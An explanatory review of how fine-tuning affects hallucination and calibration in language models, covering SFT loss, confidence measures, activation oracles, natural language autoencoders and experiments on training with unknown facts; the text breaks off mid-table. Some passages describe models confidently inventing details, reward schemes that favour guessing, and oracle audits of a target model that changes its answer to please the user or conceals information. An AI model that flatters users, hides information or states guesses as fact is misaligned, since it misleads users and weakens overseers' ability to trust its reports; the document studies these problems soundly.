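# How fine-tuning affects hallucination, calibration and partly fabricated answers in language models

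## Fine-tuning, hallucination and calibration: the background

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to give it a style, a task or a subject. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Fine-tuning can make hallucination worse, often by leading a model trained on a narrow set of examples to add made-up details to a true answer and state all of it with equal confidence.

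### From text predictor to chat model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, adjusting its weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The result is called a base model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version answers George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar. It does this because its training rewarded likely continuations of text, and web pages usually continue after answering a question.

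This stage also tends to make the model's probabilities accurate. Training minimises a loss, the average of −log *p* over real text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what was written. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain the connection in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a model put too much probability, overall, on the strings it rated as likely. Scaling those probabilities down by a single factor would lower the loss, so a model that has reached a minimum cannot have this fault. They compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster whose predictions of rain match how often it rains. The argument covers only one cut-off between likely and unlikely strings, which is weaker than full calibration, but researchers often find that base models are well calibrated, and chat models less so.

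The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers word by word. During this stage, it picks up the habit of answering and then stopping. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe applied to Llama 3.1, uses about a million examples for SFT.

Preference training follows, and it works on whole answers. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, by minimising

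$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the chosen answer, *y_r* the rejected one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. The language model then writes answers of its own, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards those that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Either way, the model earns its reward for being preferred. Truth counts to the extent that the judge notices it, and few judges will look up a date of birth.

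OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), made this sequence standard. Training recipes have since become more complex. Tülu 3 adds a round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Lambert describes how, by 2026, several labs train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one (nine specialists, for Kimi K3). Rewarding correct answers to checkable problems makes truth part of the training objective again, but it can also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining.

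After this training, Tülu 3 405B completes the prompt about 2006 in two sentences. It names Bush and adds the correct start and end dates of his two terms, which the prompt didn't ask for. Giving the same details about an obscure county official would require dates that the model may never have learned.

In the last stage, the model's users, such as companies or researchers, fine-tune a finished chat model, or sometimes a base model, most often with SFT and no preference training afterwards. The dataset can be very small. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. It calls for realistic prompts with correct responses, but includes no step for checking whether the model already knows the information in those responses. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January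 6, 2027. The practice continues on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thinking Machines released one called Inkling in July 2026 and offers it for fine-tuning on its own service, Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

According to VentureBeat, Tinker relies on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and is also used in many experiments. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. It replaces a large table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin tables whose product has the same shape as *W*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, thin tables of width 16 hold about 131,000 numbers in total, under 1% of the original 16.8 million. The width, called the rank, limits how complicated the change to *W* can be.

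### What the SFT loss rewards

For a prompt *x* and a given answer *y* of *T* tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ denotes the model's weights, and the term inside the logarithm is the probability the model gives to the *t*-th token of the example's answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Training lowers the average of this sum over all the examples. This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that it omits the terms for the prompt tokens.

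When a training answer states someone's birthday, the amount the date adds to the loss depends only on the probability the model gives it. If the model has learned the date and gives it a probability of 0.95, the date adds about 0.05. If the model has not learned the date and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, the date adds 5.9. The formula has no separate term for whether the model could have produced the date before training, so training makes the date more probable in both cases. The push is stronger for the unlearned date because the pressure on a token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, which is about 0.05 for the learned date and nearly 1 for the unlearned one.

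Several recent papers make the same point by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. In *GFT* (2026), the implied reward is 1 for an exact match with the given answer and 0 for anything else, so a true answer in other words, an honest "I don't know" and a fabrication all get 0. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) argues that the weighting that goes with this reward concentrates training on improbable tokens. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticizes SFT for treating every given answer as equally and maximally good, whatever the model's current competence.

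Suppose the model, asked about the unknown birthday, would have declined 60% of the time, but the training answer gives a date. Training can lower the loss by memorising that date, which helps on one example, or by moving probability from declining to answering, which helps on every similar example. One would expect the model to learn the more general change first. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that a small model learned the question-and-answer format within one or two passes over the data and the unknown facts only later. If training stops in between, the model has learned to give a date without learning the correct one. Its probabilities over the 365 days might still be reasonable, but a reader who sees only one date, stated plainly, can't tell how uncertain the model was.

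The problem comes from pairing the loss with answers that someone else wrote from their own knowledge. The same loss would teach a model to say "I don't know" if the training answers said so in the right places. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured the mismatch between such answers and a model's knowledge in ordinary data. They split the answers in OASST1, a crowd-written set of assistant conversations, into single claims. For each claim that required knowledge, they had another model write five questions, then sampled two replies per question from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model. A claim counted as known if at least two of its questions drew a supporting reply and no more than two drew a contradicting one. By this test, the model knew 79.4% of the claims, but ordinary SFT trains it to reproduce the rest too. A larger model would presumably know more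 of the claims, and a stricter test would count fewer as known.

### Lost facts and invented answers

When a fine-tuned model gives a wrong answer, it may have been able to give the right one before fine-tuning (a lost fact), or it may never have had the right answer and produced something plausible instead (an invented answer). The remedy for lost facts is to protect what the model knows during fine-tuning, while the remedy for invented answers is to teach the model to decline to answer. Studies tend to measure only one of these errors and call it hallucination.

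Kaplan and colleagues are explicit about it. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. To find such questions they ask each one under several differently composed prompts. A fact is known if the model gets it right every time and unknown if it never does, and they discard everything between. They train on 8,000 facts of each sort and test on held-out known facts, meaning known facts that they kept out of the training set. Every error on that test is therefore a lost fact, and an invented answer cannot show up in it at all. (LoRA offers less protection here than its frozen weights suggest. It left accuracy on held-out known facts somewhere between 0.78 and 0.84, against 0.78 for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.96 when the training set contained no unknown facts.)

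Becker and colleagues instead ask the fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and check each claim against Wikipedia. After ordinary SFT on OASST1, 36% of Qwen's claims were supported. Lost facts and invented answers both lower this score, because it does not separate claims the base model could have got right from claims it never could. Becker and colleagues also argue that unknown training targets push a model to make claims beyond its knowledge, and they cite Kaplan and colleagues among the work that established this as a driver of hallucination. But Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts *within* the model's knowledge, a different problem that is easily confused with the first because both are called hallucination.

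In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction within a single model, without fine-tuning, between errors it makes because it lacks the knowledge and errors it makes despite having it. They sampled six replies to each question and counted a model as knowing the answer if all six were right and as lacking the knowledge if none was. They then changed the prompt, sometimes only by adding an example and a request to be factual, and the three models they tested gave wrong answers to 4% to 24% of the questions they had been counted as knowing. An instruction to be precise "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of those errors, depending on the model and the setting, but never more than about 3% of the errors made for lack of knowledge. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks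 the knowledge, even when it appears to have lost a fact.

### Calibration, and three readings of confidence

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

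Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 45 of those right. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 22 of those right.

| Group | Answers | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. Now suppose fine-tuning makes the model forget 12 facts in the high-confidence group but leaves its confidence unchanged. Accuracy in that group falls to 33 out of 60, the gap grows to 0.35, and the ECE rises to 0.23. A rise in ECE after fine-tuning can therefore come from lost facts alone, so finding the cause requires looking at confidence and accuracy separately. A low ECE can also mislead. The original model got 67 of its 100 answers right, so it could have scored an ECE of zero by giving every answer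 67% confidence, but that confidence would not have helped anyone identify the wrong answers. For this reason, many studies also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Giving every answer 67% confidence would yield an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

There are at least three ways to measure a model's confidence. The first is the probability the model gives to its answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second is the confidence the model states when asked, such as "80% sure". The third is the model's behaviour, above all whether it answers or declines. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call these signals "not interchangeable", and users normally see only the text. Confidence is harder to measure for long answers because the probability of a paragraph depends as much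 on its phrasing as on its facts, which is one reason to score such answers claim by claim.

The readings do disagree in practice. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Such varied answers suggest that no single date had a high probability, yet the model never abstained. On multiple-choice questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for word probabilities, while in English the two were about equal. The gap remained on questions where both methods of asking produced the same answer.

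The most careful comparison comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-choice factual questions, and it got 63.7% right. To calibrate its word probabilities, they had to divide the underlying scores by 4.1, which indicates that the raw probabilities were much too extreme. When they added a fifth option, to abstain, GPT-4o chose it on 56.6% of the questions. It abstained more often when its earlier confidence was lower, and was equally likely to abstain or answer at a confidence of about 77%. Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention beyond what word probability could predict alone, although it was worse than word probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

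Abstention therefore depends on both the model's confidence and the threshold below which it declines to answer, and that threshold shifts easily. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions. When Gemma 3 27B was told to decline if its confidence was below a stated level, it hardly ever did so until that level reached 80%. With a paraphrase of the instruction and the level at 100%, it declined every time. A fine-tuned model that stops saying "I don't know" may have become more confident in its answers, or it may only have lowered its threshold.

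### Five explanations

Researchers have offered five accounts of why fine-tuned models mix truth with confident invention.

- Fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because the answers it copies contain facts it does not have, and it learns to supply a specific answer whether or not it knows one.
- New facts disturb old ones: the changes to the weights that store the new material damage what the model had stored about similar things.
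- Further fine-tuning undoes preference training, and with it the habits of hedging and declining that the chat model had acquired.
- The model takes on a different kind of speaker, one whom the examples suggest, and goes on to write as such a person would on other subjects too.
- Preference training itself produced the overconfidence, by rewarding answers that sounded sure and complete, so the fault was already there when the user's fine-tuning began.

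## Reported cases of fine-tuned models that mix truth and invention

Some of the best-documented examples of mixed truth and invention come from models fine-tuned to describe the inner workings of other models. Researchers can often check these descriptions easily against the text the other model was processing.

### Activation oracles

A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer until it can predict the next token. People can't directly read these lists, called activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read them. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, the target. Researchers run the target on some text, record its activations, and give them to the oracle with a question in plain English, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment.

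The activations enter through placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt. At each placeholder, near the start of the oracle's processing, its own activation *h* becomes

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where *v* is the activation from the target. The scaling gives the added list the same overall size as *h*, whichever layer of the target it came from.

The rest is supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, on about one million examples. Roughly 600,000 of them ask the oracle for the words just before or after the point where the researchers recorded the activations. The others ask about the target's system prompt (the instructions that tell a chat model how to behave) or ask a yes/no question about a text. Training an oracle from Qwen3-8B takes only about 10 hours on one high-end chip.

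Oracles can recover real information. In one test, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations. But Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle often guesses wrongly, and that it will answer even when its confidence is low, because its training did not teach it to express uncertainty. Anthropic, the AI company where several of them work, warned in a summary of the method that oracles might "confabulate plausible guesses".

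In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the publicly released oracles for Qwen3, mostly on the 32-billion-parameter version, using tasks unlike those in the training data. They asked the oracles what the target model was unsure about, or what alternatives it was considering, at points in its worked solutions to problems in geometry, physics, logic and other subjects. An AI judge rated 49.4% of 77 replies as vague. A typical vague reply was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any maths problem and is hard to call false.

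The more specific replies were often wrong. In one problem, the target was counting the ways to arrange plates around a table when some of the plates are identical. The oracle's reply was that the target was considering arrangements of the letters in the word "BANANA", a stock textbook example. The reply had the right kind of problem, since both involve counting arrangements with repeated items, but the actual problem contained no letters. In another problem, about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's replies mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens. These replies matched the actual problem only in being about a word problem involving quantities.

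On arithmetic, the oracle had to predict the target's answer before the target had written anything. It answered "The number 10" for all four problems that Jakkli and colleagues list, though the correct answers range from −8,369 to 2,408. They add that the correct number might have ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, but they did not test this.

Their most tightly controlled experiment gave the oracle activations for identical words and changed only whether the target had the information it needed. They wrote 25 pairs of puzzles. In each pair, one puzzle included everything needed to solve it, such as the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other left something out, giving only the pool's floor area. They took 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from the target's solutions, then spliced the fragments from the complete puzzles into solutions to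 the incomplete ones.

In 53 of 54 cases, the model gave the same verdict on whether information was missing for a fragment from a complete puzzle as for the same fragment in an incomplete one. It reported missing information for 59% of the fragments when the puzzle was complete and 57% when it was incomplete. It almost never identified what was missing. The detailed results show no successes, and the summary shows one.

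#### When a right answer proves little

Jakkli and colleagues also warn against giving the oracle too much credit for correct answers. It is trained mostly to recover nearby words, so it may reconstruct the text around the activation and paraphrase it, a problem known as text inversion. If the target has just written about modular arithmetic, the oracle's answer that the target is unsure about modular arithmetic shows little about the target's internal state.

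To see how much this mattered, they collected 2,300 points at which the target was about to revise its reasoning, and asked the oracle why. About 10% of the oracle's replies were both correct and specific. About 5% remained after they removed cases that an ordinary model could answer from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 solutions to give the target a different reason for the revision. The oracle's reply changed correctly in eight of the 15, and each of those eight replies repeated a keyword from just before the activation.

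An oracle can also answer from general knowledge, because it is itself a capable language model and shares its original training with the target. When the auditors asked what Qwen was concealing about politically sensitive events in China, the oracle did as well or better without activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of the audit, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

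Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, dispute the audit's finding that the oracle was close to chance at detecting when the target had changed its answer to please the user. (Nanda is an author of both papers.) Bauer and colleagues point out that Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On their own version of the task, this gave 50% accuracy, but the probabilities behind the answers separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. This is a good reason to distrust accuracy figures here, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because the audit also reported an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60. Bauer and colleagues do accept that hallucination is a problem, and they reduce it by retraining the oracle or resampling its answers.

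None of this shows that fine-tuning made the oracle more inclined to invent. The audit's controls were ordinary models that saw only text and oracles that received no activations, so they test only whether the oracle is reading the activations. Karvonen and colleagues did compare oracles with untuned copies in one experiment. They trained targets on the biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave the target only a name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. For the open-weight models, the untuned copies got about 5% right and the oracles about 14%. Fine-tuning therefore improved accuracy, although most answers were still wrong. The comparison doesn't show how often the untuned copies invented an answer and how often they gave no usable one.

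### Natural language autoencoders

A second method of reading activations produces the same mixture, and here researchers have counted it claim by claim. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a short description *z*. The other, the reconstructor *R*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the average error

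$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller. A true statement therefore raises the reward only if it helps the reconstructor reduce that error.

Before this stage, both copies go through supervised fine-tuning on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show Opus the opening of a text and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" where the text breaks off. The verbalizer learns to produce Opus's description from the activation alone. This training is necessary because an unmodified copy of the model, which has never received activations as input, writes nonsense.

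The descriptions of model activations in Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), are useful but can include invented details. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet about a hungry rabbit, the description of its activation gave "rabbit" as the planned rhyme. Replacing the rabbit content in the description with mouse content, and feeding the difference back into the model, changed the rhyme about half the time. But the same description quoted a line, "Wearing my white jacket", that appeared nowhere in the prompt. The announcement uses that line to illustrate the method's main limitation.

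Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract each checkable claim and compare it with the text. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% of claims naming a person, place or work and 24% of claims about details, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), a follow-up study posted on the Alignment Forum. The false claims were usually related to the subject. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a real historical source that did not appear in the passage. Haiku made some mistakes in judging the claims, but probably too few to explain such a large gap between these rates.

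Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly flat through reinforcement learning. One might have expected training to reduce that rate, because deleting a true claim from a description generally hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one did.

The follow-up study found that the problem could get worse. The researchers trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and varied only the descriptions used for the initial fine-tuning. With normal descriptions, Claude Opus 4.8 rated 21% of the verbalizer's claims as true after that stage and 7.6% as true after reinforcement learning. In another run, the researchers told Claude to write descriptions related to the text but false. The share of true claims was then 0.08% after the initial fine-tuning and 0.7% at the end. The two versions reconstructed activations almost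 equally well, recovering 70% and 68% of the variation.

This experiment shows that fine-tuning examples can strongly affect how much a model invents, even after a long second stage of training with a different goal. It doesn't show that fine-tuning can make a truthful model untruthful, because there was no truthful verbalizer to start with.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned their verbalizers into activation oracles by fine-tuning them on questions and answers. They report that these oracles "hallucinate confidently". One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers found such errors harder to spot than those in the free descriptions, because the oracle can build a plausible story around the question.

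### Models fine-tuned on a specialist subject

In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) imitated a small company fine-tuning a model to teach it about a particular subject. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7b-chat, with four passes over 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library. GPT-4 then compared the model's answers to the test questions with reference answers, and marked 44% as correct, 38% as correct with extra details, and 18% as wrong. The model's answers averaged 86 words, against 48 for the reference answers.

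Nobody checked whether the extra details were true, so the 38% is not a reliable count of answers that mix truth and invention. In the example Porwal and colleagues give, the addition is a correct warning that fine-tuning can require a lot of computing power. They also didn't score the model before fine-tuning, and a chat model like Llama 2 may already have been just as wordy.

In a more informative test, they asked the tuned model to describe 39 individual functions and settings from the library. It correctly described 20 of the 23 whose names reveal their purpose, such as `cancel_job`, but only 3 of the 16 with less helpful names. They then took nine functions that the model had both described and retrieved correctly, and asked it to pick each real name out of a list of similar made-up ones. It identified one of the nine. The model probably inferred many of its correct descriptions from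 the names, which leads to wrong descriptions when the names are unhelpful.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune from the Llama-3.1-8B family, with its general-purpose counterpart. The medical model did worse on both tests of how well it understood medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. An analysis of the models' components suggested that fine-tuning had left the stored knowledge largely in place but made the model rely too heavily on the components that respond to jargon. The study did not measure how much either model makes up in longer answers.

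Studies of models that interpret medical images conflict on whether specialist fine-tuning reduces hallucination. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026), general models did better than medical ones of the same size on every type of image. But one of the two pairs compares Qwen3-VL with MedGemma, which Google built from its own Gemma models, so the difference could come from the starting model. *MedHallTune* (2025) reports that the best medical models resist hallucination better than the strongest general ones. It also reports that fine-tuning on its examples, which were designed to reduce hallucination, improved both general and medical models. According to *MedHallu* (2025), a test of how well models detect medical hallucinations, earlier studies had found that fine-tuned models hallucinate less than general-purpose ones. The effect of specialist fine-tuning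 on hallucination evidently varies, and what the training examples contain seems to matter a good deal.

### Commercial fine-tuning services

AI companies have also sold fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads questions and answers and the company returns a private version of its model. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used such services to train three OpenAI models and two of Google's Gemini models on September 2024 news, profiles of fictional people, changes to medical guidelines, and made-up new names for functions in scikit-learn, a popular programming library. The researchers knew the right answers because they had chosen or invented the facts, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply matched.

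After up to 30 passes over the data, the OpenAI models could repeat nearly all the news answers and personal details. On reworded questions, the three models scored 56% to 98% for the news and 19% to 89% for the fictional people. One of those people, Zihipel, weighs 189 pounds. Untuned GPT-4o replied that it could find no information about this, while the tuned version answered 189 to the training question and 126 to the reworded one. The tuned model also correctly gave 103 degrees as the temperature at the first pitch of a baseball game. When the researchers reworded that question, it answered 93 degrees, in a fluent full sentence that gave the correct stadium and date.

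The mixture of truth and invention was even clearer in answers to programming questions. Scikit-learn has a function called `chi2`, and untuned GPT-4o named it correctly. Wu and colleagues trained the model to use the name `chi_squared` instead. When they asked for a line of code using the function, the tuned model imported `chi2_stat` from the correct part of the library. That part of the library has no function called `chi2_stat`, and the training data had not introduced one. The three OpenAI models answered only 6% to 18% of such coding questions correctly.

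Wu and colleagues also changed the dates in the news questions to future ones, so that the right response was to decline. The tuned OpenAI models declined only 4% to 10% of the time. They might, for example, give the temperature from the 2024 game for a game that had not yet taken place. The researchers report no matching figure for the untuned models, so it is unknown how much tuning changed this rate.

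The Gemini models, by contrast, learned almost none of the new facts, even in the original wording, and mostly kept replying that they knew of no such person. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts therefore does not always make a model invent answers. The results may differ because the two companies' services trained the models in different ways or with different intensity.

### A developer's anecdote

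Developers' own reports often describe the mixture more vividly, but their checks are much weaker. In *A Very Fine Untuning* (2026), Rusina describes fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on about 1,000 questions and answers to try to make a chatbot sound more like her. She asked the tuned and untuned versions the same 22 questions, with the same instructions and access to the same documents, and graded the replies herself. The untuned model made some mistakes, especially in calculating her age. Tuning added hallucinations to about 25% of the answers, or five or six of the 22.

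Some replies combined correct facts about Rusina with nonsense. When asked about her children, the tuned model once searched her documents for an "Eric Perez", whom she had never heard of. She saw similar rates with GPT-4.1 and with smaller open-weight models. In Russian, the tuned model sometimes broke the grammar and made up words, which suggests that the training had damaged it more generally. The activation oracles, by contrast, made fluent, confident errors.

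### How strong the evidence is

A case can provide good evidence that mixed answers occur without providing good evidence that fine-tuning caused them. The table starts with the cases where the evidence for fine-tuning as the cause is strongest.

| Case | Comparison with an untuned model | Evidence of mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: commercial services | Same model, but only in examples for new facts | A few examples; most answers are short |
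| UltraMedical | General-purpose counterpart | None; measures jargon and overconfidence |
| Rusina: personal chatbot | Same model, same 22 questions | Yes, graded by the developer |
| Natural language autoencoders | None possible in the usual sense; one study varied the training examples | Strong; judged claim by claim |
| Activation oracles | Same model, for accuracy only | Clear examples, but no count of true and false claims |
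| Porwal and colleagues: software library | None | Extra details counted but not checked |
| Medical image models | Mostly between different models, with conflicting results | None; overall scores only |

Of the reported cases in which answers visibly mix fact and invention, only Rusina's anecdote compares the same model before and after tuning, and it covers just 22 questions. This comparison is hard to make for models that read activations, because an untuned model can barely do the task. For ordinary questions, researchers could easily question the same model before and after fine-tuning and check every claim in both answers.

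## The view that fine-tuning teaches a model to guess

In a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, made the best-known case that fine-tuning teaches a model to guess. Berkeley News published a recording, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. If this view is right, the same model should invent more answers after training on facts it lacks than after training on facts it already has.

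### The argument

In The Decoder's account of the lecture, Schulman described a language model as holding a kind of network of facts from its original training, which fine-tuning teaches it to turn into answers. If the fine-tuning data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi", a model that has this fact stored learns to report what it has. Another question might ask for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model has never come across *Solo*, it can't connect the correct answer to anything it has stored, so it learns to give a title whether or not it has one stored.

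Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, set the argument out more fully the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). He limits it to questions that a model has to answer from memory, as opposed to tasks like summarising a supplied text or writing a story. Goldberg argues that when the model doesn't already have a training answer stored, memorising it does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Generalising from it, which is the purpose of fine-tuning, teaches the model to make things up. A trainer could avoid this by leaving out the answers the model lacks, but can't tell which ones those are, because a correct answer looks the same whether or not the model has it stored.

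Both men thought the problem would be worse when developers train a small model to copy a larger one's answers, as in the recipe for the Alpaca model. The larger model has more facts, so the small model would have to guess more of the answers. Goldberg adds that the small model may learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the larger model lacked the answers.

The argument is older than the lecture. Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had put it in terms of probability. Let *h* be a fact that the person writing the training answers knows, and *x* an answer. A model that imitates this person without having *h* gives each answer the probability

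$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling an answer from this distribution is equivalent to picking a value of *h* at random, weighted by the probability the model assigns it, and then writing what someone who had seen that value would write. For an unfamiliar birthday, the model in effect picks a plausible date and states it in the confident tone of someone who had looked it up.

Schulman and Goldberg both concluded that supervised fine-tuning was not enough. It can teach a model phrases for expressing doubt, but not when to use them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and loses reward for the wrong ones, so it should learn to answer from what it knows or decline to answer. Schulman admitted that the rewards of the time were too crude for this. OpenAI's reward model gave no useful measure of how much better one answer was than another, and the people judging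 the answers often couldn't check them. He also said that ChatGPT's long answers were very rarely entirely wrong but often mixed right and wrong information.

Readers of Goldberg's post raised two serious objections. One was based on OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which models trained with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both the base models and the models trained with RLHF. Another reader replied that the advantage over RLHF held only for the largest model. But OpenAI had measured hallucination on tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, which Goldberg's argument doesn't cover. The other objection, which only an experiment could settle, was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights would store the new fact along with the habit of stating it, so the model would then know the fact it was stating.

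### Training on facts a model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment for this view in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short factual questions built from Wikidata, a public database. The questions covered 12 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a place's capital.

Goldberg's obstacle was that nobody can see what a model knows. Gekhman and colleagues got round it by asking each question many times. They used 10 different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind of question. Under each prompt they took one greedy answer, which the model builds by choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, in which chance plays a part. That makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

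| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right under all 10 prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right under some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, but at least one sampled answer right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
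| Unknown | No answer right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

They avoided made-up facts because many of these would contradict something the model already knew. Teaching it that Barack Obama was born in London, for example, would replace a fact instead of adding one. The Unknown label also appeared to be mostly accurate, since no model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right after fine-tuning.

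Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of Unknown questions across training sets that each contained 6,142 questions with their correct answers. They trained the model for 50 passes over the data, by which time it could reproduce every training answer. The test questions shared no names or answers with the training questions, so the model had to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning.

Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown questions rose, however long training lasted. To check whether this was only because Unknown questions took the place of more useful ones, Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown questions without replacing them and trained again. This made almost no difference when they stopped training at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes. After 50 passes, the model trained with the Unknown questions was clearly worse than the one trained without them,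 and the gap grew with the Unknown share.

The harm came late because the model learned the Unknown answers slowly. At the best stopping point, it could reproduce most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. The experiment also addresses the objection about storing new facts. Gekhman and colleagues trained all the weights, and the model eventually stored every new fact, but its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned them.

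Training on a single category at a time shows where the errors were:

| Training questions | Test accuracy, best stopping point | Test accuracy, 50 passes | HighlyKnown test questions, best stopping point | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
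| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

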